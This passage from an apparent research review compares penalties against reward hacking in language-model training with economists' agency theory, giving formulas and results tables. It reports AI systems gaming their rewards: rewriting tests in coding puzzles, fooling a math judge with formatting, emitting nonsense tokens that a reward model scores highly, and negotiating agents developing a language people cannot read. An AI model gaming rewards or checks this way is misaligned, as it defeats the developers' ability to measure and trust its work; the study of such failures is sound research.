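- In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded average speed, and an unpenalized policy learned to block a motorway's on-ramps so that the cars already on it could move freely.
- In a simulated pandemic, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In the insulin simulation, the proxy overemphasized cost.
- In a small grid world, a robot received credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
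- The language-model test used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher values are better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL over actions | KL over states and actions | Chi-squared over states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
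| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as over actions | 16.94 |

In the insulin simulation, nearly all the benefit came from comparing the states that policies visit instead of their actions, and the choice of divergence hardly mattered. In the grid world, using chi-squared divergence instead of KL made more difference than comparing states. For a language model that gives a single answer, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, and the small advantage of chi-squared over KL was within the variation between runs. The choice between states and actions would matter more for a model that uses tools or holds long conversations.

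These results compare each penalty at its best coefficient, which is fairer than using the same coefficient for all. A developer who cannot measure true reward might not find those coefficients. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the chi-squared and state-based penalties worked over a wider range of settings.

### Rényi penalties on stretched rewards

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties on rewards they had made heavy-tailed. They standardized a proxy reward model's scores and raised them to a power while keeping their signs. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. This keeps the answers in the same order, but if the original scores are Gaussian, any power above 2 makes the new scores heavy-tailed.

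The experiments used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 1,500 steps with powers of 1, 6, 8 and 10. A 0.5-billion-parameter model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger reward model supplied the gold reward on 128 held-out prompts. The penalties tested were KL divergence and Rényi divergence of every whole-number order from 2 to 10.

When rewards were stretched under a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed while proxy reward generally kept climbing. When a Rényi divergence penalty replaced the KL penalty, gold reward typically rose and then levelled off at every order from 2 upwards. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead of stretching them produced the same pattern.

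In another experiment, the extreme rewards came from the reward model's weaknesses. The policy learned to produce strings of tokens that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highly even when they made no sense. The score from a separate reward model rose and then fell under a KL penalty, but rose and approached a plateau under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4.

The experiments used a coefficient of 1 throughout, which favours the Rényi penalties. A policy's Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than its KL divergence, so the same coefficient gives a penalty at least as heavy. In theory no KL coefficient is adequate for a truly heavy-tailed reward, but the experiments did not test whether a larger one would have prevented the collapse in practice. Zhang and colleagues' theorem limits only the gain in proxy reward, so it does not guarantee the better gold rewards seen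 in the experiments.

Stretching the scores would not have affected best-of-n or a quantilizer, which use only the order of the scores. The collapse happened because the objective depends on the size of each score. A developer who distrusts the size of extreme scores can therefore keep the KL penalty and change the reward.

### Bounding the reward

The simplest change is to clip the reward at a maximum. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the tilted policy's normalizing constant Z is at least 1, so no answer becomes more than exp(B/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. The KL divergence is then at most B/β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit of this form and treats B as a setting that controls how far the policy can move. With B = 1 and β = 0.2, the limit on the increase in an answer's probability is about 148 times. With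 B = 10 and the same β, it is e⁵⁰, which gives no protection in practice.

Wang and colleagues tested bounded rewards with methods that steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. Reward hacking occurred with the original rewards, and bounding the rewards reduced it. They also cite earlier work recommending a reward that rises quickly at first and then gradually levels off.

Clipping works well when the highest scores are errors. In the three-answer example, a cap of 1 gives B and C the same score. The policy then outputs B at least four times as often as C, however weak the penalty. As the penalty weakens, true utility approaches 0.80 without declining.

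The same cap reduces utility if the highest scores are correct. Suppose C really has a utility of 2. The clipped reward is the same for B and C, so average utility approaches only 1.2, whereas a policy that always gave C would earn 2. The loss is more serious when the stakes are high, as with Kwa and colleagues' trading agent.

Wang and colleagues argue that a cap alone is not enough, because a KL penalty also preserves the reference policy's biases. In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1 and these values as rewards, the neutral answer's share rises only to 23%. Rewards of 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one raise it to 69%. They prove that the best bounded reward gives the maximum to every answer whose value is above a prompt-specific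 threshold and zero to every answer below it. In tests judged by GPT-4, their method won or tied more than 66% of comparisons on average.

The proof assumes that the learned reward is the user's true utility. When it isn't, exaggerating the differences can also exaggerate the learned reward's errors. In the three-answer example with B = 2 and β = 1, the rule gives the maximum to C alone, and true utility falls from 0.40 to 0.24.

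Bounding the reward limits the damage from extreme reward errors, but it does not help when a bad answer earns an ordinary score. In Damani and colleagues' coding puzzles, the pass-or-fail reward could never exceed 1, but the model still learned to rewrite the tests.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues penalize the size of the training gradient rather than modifying the reward or the reference policy. The gradient measures how strongly proxy reward responds to small changes in the model's parameters. Subtracting a multiple of its squared length from the training objective steers the model away from sharp peaks, where a slight change loses a lot of reward, and towards broad plateaus.

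The paper argues that sharp peaks in a reward model's scores are usually errors. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a reward model that gives two nearly identical answers very different scores must be wrong about them. Suppose the scores differ by 3 but the true utilities differ by at most 0.2. The reward model then predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time, when the real figure is at most 55%. The paper proves that the more often a policy produces such pairs, the worse the reward model's predictions are on its answers.

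The proof assumes that actions vary continuously and that the policy's choices follow a Gaussian distribution, neither of which is true of text. It also covers only sharp errors. A reward model that gives slightly too much credit for each extra word makes a smooth error, and a gradient penalty may not prevent a policy from exploiting it.

The penalty takes little time to compute. The program calculates the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference. In one set of experiments, this increased the time for each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

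The team compared this alternative with a KL penalty on general instructions, using grid search to choose the best strength for each method. GPT-4.1 Nano compared the trained models' answers with reference answers.

| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
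| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

All the reinforcement learning runs used early stopping. The KL penalty still beat training without a penalty at every size, so its benefit in this experiment went beyond that of early stopping. This differs from Gao and colleagues' 2022 result.

The gradient penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was larger on school mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer, but a policy trained without a penalty learned to mislead it with extra brackets and formatting tags. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, final accuracy was 1.9% without a penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with a gradient penalty. With a rule-based reward, the accuracies were 72.9%, 72.4% and 75.7%, in the same order.

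Ackermann and colleagues compared KL penalties in most detail with a related method that keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. They found that as the gradient shrank late in each period between resets, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained this way won 78.1% of comparisons, against 62.2% with a fixed reference policy. The ordinary KL penalty did not match this method's gold reward at any coefficient.

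In theory, resets should not raise the gold reward–KL frontier. If each training period reached its exact optimum, i periods with a coefficient of β would give the same policy as one period with a coefficient of β/i. The improvement must come from real training not reaching that optimum, which makes it hard to predict where else resets will help. They made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won 82.0% of comparisons with resets and 82.5% without.

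### Discounting uncertain judgments

Another method, SignCert-PO by Ono and colleagues, changes how much each answer contributes to a training step. It does this by estimating how easily the reward model's score for an answer could switch from above the average for its prompt to below it, or the reverse.

A reward model's final layer multiplies a list of features by a list of weights and adds up the results. An answer's lead over the average therefore depends on those weights and on how far its features lie from the average features. The smallest change to the weights that would reverse the judgment has size

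Δ = (distance of the score from the average) / (distance of the features from the average)

The method then multiplies the answer's usual contribution by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error the developer wants to guard against. Suppose two answers both score one point above average, but one has features 2 units from the average and the other 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.05, the first keeps 90% of its contribution and the second keeps 50%. With ε = 0.2, the first keeps 60%, but the second has a factor of −1, so training makes it less likely even though the reward model scored it above average. In practice, the program sets ε for each batch from that batch's values of Δ.

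SignCert-PO needs only the reward model and the policy's current answers, so it takes less compute than training several reward models. Ono and colleagues tested it with Pythia and Qwen2.5 models on Reddit summaries and general instructions. With a gold reward model as the judge, it had the highest win rate in most settings against four alternatives, including ordinary GRPO-style training and an ensemble that used the uncertainty-weighted method from Coste and colleagues.

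The formulas can show that a judgment would survive small changes to the final layer, but not that it is correct. If the features are misleading, for example because they represent length more clearly than accuracy, every setting of the final layer near the current one may repeat the same mistake. A large error can look more reliable than a small one, because Δ grows with the distance between the answer's score and the average. If two answers have equally unusual features, and the reward model overrates one by four points and the other by one, the first has four times the Δ of the second.

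## What the results mean for the economists' advice to weaken incentives

The standard advice from economists who study pay is that when a measure captures only part of a job, employers should tie less pay to it, and sometimes none. A KL penalty is similar because it weakens the proxy reward's influence on a language model. The comparison works well for the rise-and-fall curves of 2022. It fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed, mainly because KL divergence is then a poor gauge of how weak the incentive is.

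### Paying less for part of a job

The advice to weaken incentives comes from agency theory, which studies how a principal, such as an employer, can motivate an agent whose effort is hard to observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discuss a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not cover.

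In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they do not. If the teacher is indifferent to risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay per unit of measured skill is

b = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose both tasks are worth 1 per unit. If each unit of teaching to the test displaces half a unit of the other task, the best rate is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best rate is zero. If it instead adds half a unit, because the two tasks support each other, the best rate is 1.5.

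Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home renovation leads to a stronger result. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless if the contractor neglects the unmeasured part, and the contractor finds an hour on either task equally burdensome. Even a tiny bonus for finishing on time would then lead the contractor to spend every hour on meeting the deadline. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This result depends on people willingly doing some work without a bonus.

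George Baker's papers of 1992 and 2002 consider measures that an agent can raise through actions of little value. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, build on the 2002 version. One list of numbers, v, gives the amount that each action adds to true value, and another, m, gives the amount that it adds to the measure. Each list defines a direction, and the angle between them measures distortion. With quadratic costs of effort, the best bonus rate is

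b = (v · m)/(|m|² + rσ²)

where v · m is the sum of the products of matching entries, |m|² is the sum of the squares of m, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ² is the variance of measured performance. If nothing else changes, a wider angle means a lower rate, which reaches zero at 90 degrees. A school system can therefore be right to give informative tests but not pay teachers for the scores.

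### A bonus that also rewards gaming

Suppose a worker chooses an amount of real effort, a, and an amount of gaming, g, at personal costs of a²/2 and g²/2. The measure is a + 2g, but only real effort has value. With a bonus of b per unit of the measure, the worker does best by choosing a = b and g = 2b. The employer has to pay enough to cover the worker's costs, so the surplus they share is the value of the work minus both costs:

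b − b²/2 − (2b)²/2 = b − 2.5b²

The surplus peaks at 0.1 when b is 0.2 and is negative when b is above 0.4. If the employer could pay for real effort directly, the surplus would be 0.5. A small enough bonus always helps here, because the surplus initially rises by one unit per unit of b.

Gaming may do harm as well as waste effort. If each unit of gaming does harm h, the surplus becomes (1 − 2h)b − 2.5b², and the best rate is (1 − 2h)/5. When h is above 0.5, every positive bonus lowers the surplus, so the best rate is zero.

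| Bonus rate | Measured performance | Surplus, no harm | Surplus, h = 0.25 | Surplus, h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.025 | −0.045 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0 | −0.140 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.200 | −0.480 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | −0.300 | −0.600 | −1.020 |

In Baker's terms, the angle between value and measure is 63 degrees when gaming does no harm and 90 degrees when h is 0.5. The threshold also depends on how easy gaming is. If gaming took the worker a tenth as much effort, the worker would do ten times as much of it at any given rate, and the best rate would fall to zero once h reached 0.05.

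### KL divergence as the cost of effort

The worker maximizes b times the measure, minus the cost of effort. A policy trained with a KL penalty maximizes r − β · KL, which has the same solution as maximizing r/β − KL. The bonus rate b therefore corresponds to 1/β and the cost of effort to KL divergence, so doubling β is like halving the bonus rate.

In one simple case the two models match exactly. Suppose substance and padding in the reference policy's answers are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the reward model scores substance plus twice the padding. The tilted policy then raises average substance by 1/β and average padding by 2/β, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 2.5/β². These three values equal the worker's effort, gaming and total cost when b = 1/β.

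However, when gaming does no harm, the surplus in the bonus model eventually falls only because the employer pays for effort, much of it wasted. A developer does not pay a policy for its KL divergence, so gold reward includes no such expense. If padding is merely worthless, true utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens. It rises and then falls only if padding does increasing harm. The table compares three possibilities, including harm equal to a quarter of the square of the amount of padding.

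| 1/β | KL (nats) | Gain in utility, worthless padding | Gain, harm of 0.6 per unit | Gain, increasing harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.00 | −0.40 | −2.00 |

The last column follows the formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n. A curve of this kind supports the economists' advice, since a moderate incentive is better than none or a strong one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) had already described an example from Stiennon and colleagues' summarization work, in which the trained policy eventually scored highly with the reward model but poorly with people.

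To weaken the incentive, the developer has to raise the KL penalty coefficient or stop training sooner. Multiplying the reward by a small number is not enough. Without a penalty, an idealized training run with half the reward passes through the same policies in twice as many steps. GRPO rescales the rewards, so multiplying them all by 0.2 has no effect if the KL penalty is a separate term.

### Finding the right strength

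The employer in the example can't calculate the best rate without knowing how much of the measure comes from gaming. Measured performance is 5b, so it keeps rising steadily as b passes the rate at which surplus peaks. Another employer using the measure 2a + g would also see measured performance of 5b, but the best rate would be 0.4, which yields a surplus of 0.4. The first employer would have no surplus at that rate.

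Developers have the same problem when they look for the peak of a gold reward curve. For each of their test settings, Wang and colleagues tried a range of reward strengths with an ordinary method and kept the one that performed best before reward hacking or degenerate text appeared. Methods that avoid such a search have their own drawbacks, such as the reward lost under Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule.

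It is easier to find out whether a reward is worth using. For light-tailed rewards, as 1/β rises from zero, average true utility initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true utility among the reference policy's answers. People can estimate this covariance before any training by rating a sample of those answers. If the correlation is 0.1, about 400 independent ratings are enough to put the estimate two standard errors above zero. A positive result means a little optimization should help, but it does not show how much would maximize true utility.

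*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) shows what someone can do with better information. In the paper, a statistician publishes a formula that predicts an outcome, such as a credit score, from several characteristics. People then manipulate their characteristics to get a higher prediction.

If changing a characteristic by x costs a person c · x²/2, each person changes it by its weight in the formula divided by c. Predictions are then too high by the sum of the squared weights divided by c. With weights of 3 and 1 and c = 10, the excess is 1. Halving the weights reduces it to 0.25, but the formula then uses less of the real information in the characteristics. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, limits the sum of squared weights, so it also gives rough protection against manipulation.

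A statistician who knows the costs can do better than this. Everyone's prediction is too high by exactly 1, so subtracting 1 restores accuracy without reducing the weights. If costs depend on the percentage change instead, the weights need to shrink, and a weight of 3 becomes about 2.4. The general method is to work out how people would respond to each possible formula, then choose the one that predicts best after they have responded. Ordinary cross-validation does not reveal the problem, as Hennessy and Goodhart point out, because the held-out data come from people who had no reason to manipulate anything.

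However, some people can manipulate more easily than others. Hennessy and Goodhart describe work by Frankel and Kartik in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias. The principal then does best by committing in advance to a rule that will look inefficient afterwards. In a related model by Ball, the principal underweights some characteristics to discourage manipulation and overweights others to keep scores correct on average.

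Unlike the statistician, a developer knows exactly how much the policy is penalised for changing its behaviour, because the developer chose the KL penalty. Wang and colleagues use this knowledge to predict the tilted policy that each reward would produce, and choose a reward on that basis. Their best bounded reward exaggerates the differences between good and bad answers, so it is not a weaker version of the original.

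Neither method removes the need to know true utility. Hennessy and Goodhart assume that their statistician has accurate historical data, and Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that the learned reward is correct. Subtracting a constant from the reward would not help either, because the tilted policy depends only on differences between scores.

### When a small incentive has a large effect

In the bonus example, a small bonus causes little gaming because each extra unit of gaming is harder than the last. Heavy-tailed errors reverse this, because the same gain in average reward requires less KL divergence when it comes from rarer, more extreme answers. As a result, no positive incentive is weak enough to keep gaming small.

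The same thing happens with a worker if gaming costs log(1 + g) instead of g²/2. At a bonus rate of 0.01, the first unit of gaming costs far more than it earns. Gaming becomes profitable only above about 280 units, but from there the profit grows without limit. Cutting the rate to 0.001 raises the break-even point to about 4,200 units, but the profit beyond it still grows without limit. A worker who adjusted gradually would never start gaming, while one who considered every option would game without limit. For the same reason, training that adjusts a policy gradually might never find the policies in the heavy-tail theorems.

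Agency theory already includes cases, such as the home renovation, in which even the smallest bonus does serious damage, and the advice for them is to offer no bonus. The damage there is worse than in catastrophic Goodhart, because the homeowner ends up with a worthless job, while the utility of a policy that exploits a heavy-tailed error falls no lower, in the limit, than the reference policy's, provided that utility is light-tailed in both directions.

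When errors are heavy-tailed but have finite variance, weakening incentives still works if the developer measures how far the policy has moved with something other than KL divergence. A policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 can change average proxy reward or average true utility by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. Quantilizers and best-of-n with a small n also ensure that weak optimization has only small effects. The rule that El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest for bounded goals limits optimization directly. Under it, if citation counts had a correlation of 0.9 with scientific merit, a hiring committee could safely use them to exclude only about half the candidates.

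When the proxy favours worse answers from the start, even a weak incentive lowers true utility, whichever divergence the penalty uses. The right choice is then to give no incentive based on the proxy, as with three of the reward models that Gui and colleagues tested on coding problems.

Pass-or-fail rewards can make a moderate incentive pointless for another reason. In the earlier example, the reference policy was right twice as often as it cheated, and the tilted policy kept that ratio at every strength. If rejected answers are harmless, the strongest incentive is best when a successful cheat does less than twice as much harm as a correct answer does good, and zero incentive is best when it does more. An intermediate strength is never best for a single problem of this kind, though it can be for a collection of problems with different mixtures of correct answers and cheats.

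Even removing an incentive entirely may be hard. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers with no bonus may still teach to the test, because good scores can lead to later pay rises or affect which classes they get. A benchmark can similarly influence a language model without being part of the reward. For example, choosing the best of 20 saved copies by benchmark score is a form of best-of-20 selection.

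### Capped pay, better measures and redesigned jobs

Weaker incentives are only one of the remedies that economists propose, and several of the others resemble the alternatives to the KL penalty.

One remedy is to change the shape of the reward. *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002) studies fund managers who choose how much risk to take. Under general conditions, the best contract pays a fixed sum when the return exceeds a threshold, so the manager earns nothing extra for returns far above it. The best bounded reward in Wang and colleagues' theorem has the same form.

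Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, consider a worker who can add random noise to output without changing its average. Suppose the worker receives a share of any output above 100. A guaranteed output of 100 earns nothing, but a 50-50 gamble between 50 and 150 earns a bonus half the time. The employer can discourage such gambles by making each extra unit of output worth no more to the worker than the one before. If the worker is indifferent to risk and cannot owe the employer money, pay that rises in proportion to output is best.

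Making the reward proportional to the measure would not prevent catastrophic Goodhart, because the rare extreme answers raise the measure's average and therefore the average reward. A developer would need to cap the reward at a low level instead.

A better measure increases the surplus and justifies a stronger incentive. If each unit of gaming in the bonus example added 1 to the measure instead of 2, the best rate would rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and the surplus from 0.1 to 0.25. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. A developer can similarly improve the measure by collecting more comparisons, training a larger reward model or repairing a faulty checker. Larger reward models moved the peak of the 2022 curves farther from the reference policy, as agency theory would predict.

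An employer can also forbid an activity instead of paying less for the measure it distorts. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that such restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure, which they use to explain the rigid rules of bureaucracies. In the bonus example, preventing gaming altogether would raise the best rate to 1 and the surplus to 0.5. Similarly, if the model in Damani and colleagues' coding puzzles could not edit the test file, it could not earn a reward by rewriting the test, and the developer could still reward correct solutions strongly.

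Holmstrom and Milgrom's last remedy is to divide the work. One employee does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, and another does the rest under weak ones. This depends on each employee having a separate supply of attention. A single language model uses the same parameters for mathematics and for personal advice, so a strong reward for one can spill over into the other, as happened between multiplication problems in *Wrong the Same Way*. Training separate models would be closer to hiring two workers.

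### Where a language model differs from a worker

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's agency model to an AI agent that divides limited resources among several aspects of quality, only some of which an evaluation covers. Let w be the true importance of an aspect and r its weight in the evaluation. The agent behaves as if the aspect's importance were λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it and (1 − λ)w if not, where λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Dividing this apparent importance by w gives a distortion index for each aspect.

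Suppose accuracy, pleasantness and candour are equally important, with w = 1, but the evaluation gives them weights of 0.5, 2 and 0. If λ is 0.5, the distortion indices are 0.75, 1.5 and 0.5. Equal shares of effort would be best, but if quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts about 18% into accuracy, 73% into pleasantness and 8% into candour. Reducing λ to 0.1 changes the shares to about 31%, 41% and 28%.

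Wang and Huang prove that aspects outside the evaluation never get more than the ideal amount of effort, and usually get less. For example, *Alignment of Language Agents* describes agents that were rewarded only for successful negotiation and developed an effective negotiating language that people could not understand.

A developer can calculate the evaluation's weights by differentiating the reward model, which an employer cannot do with a human supervisor. But the index also requires the true weights, which Wang and Huang would estimate from experts or users. Effort depends on how an index compares with the others, so an index above 1 is not always a sign of too much effort, although they interpret it that way. If pleasantness had an index of 5.5 and accuracy 1.05, accuracy would get less than 4% of the effort.

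The paper also argues that hacking gets worse without limit as agents gain tools, because interactions between tools create new aspects of quality faster than developers can evaluate them. Suppose each tool adds one aspect, a tenth of all pairs of tools add another, and developers can evaluate one aspect per tool. Coverage then falls from 69% with 10 tools to 17% with 100. But the model does not imply an unlimited loss. With square-root returns and indices of 1.5 for covered aspects and 0.5 for the rest, the loss relative to the ideal is 7% at 69% coverage and 13% at 17%, but 2% at 1%, because an evaluation that covers almost nothing can draw little effort away from everything else.

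A larger difficulty is that the best value of λ in this model is always zero, because an agent unaffected by the evaluation would pursue the principal's goal on its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom's workers also do useful work for a fixed wage. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the reference policy's behaviour, which developers use rewards to improve. The case for removing the reward entirely is therefore weaker for a language model, unless the reward makes its answers worse from the start.

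*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes the standard theory that performance pay also exposes workers to risk, so firms have to pay higher wages to compensate them. The theory predicts weaker incentives in more uncertain environments, but studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not consistently found that pattern. If rσ² were 5 in the bonus example, the best rate would fall from 0.2 to 0.1. This reason for weakening incentives does not apply to training, because a policy needs no compensation for an unpredictable reward. Noise in a reward model still matters, but only because optimization favours answers that score too highly by chance.

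The most basic difference is that a worker decides how to respond to an incentive. Training changes a policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and the policy cannot refuse the change, although *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a language model as implicitly accepting or rejecting a contract. Removing a bad reward therefore does not undo its effects on a policy, which keeps its learned behavior until further training changes it, whereas a worker can stop gaming a measure as soon as the bonus ends.

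The economic model may fit deployed agents better, because they can take the terms of a task into account when they act. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models changed their behaviour in response to contracts, to whether others could observe them and to how researchers described the situation. But in one of these, an online shopping task by Phelps and Ranson, a model's earlier alignment training could also override what the user wanted. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that an incentive, however the designer describes it, affects an agent only if it enters the agent's decision problem.
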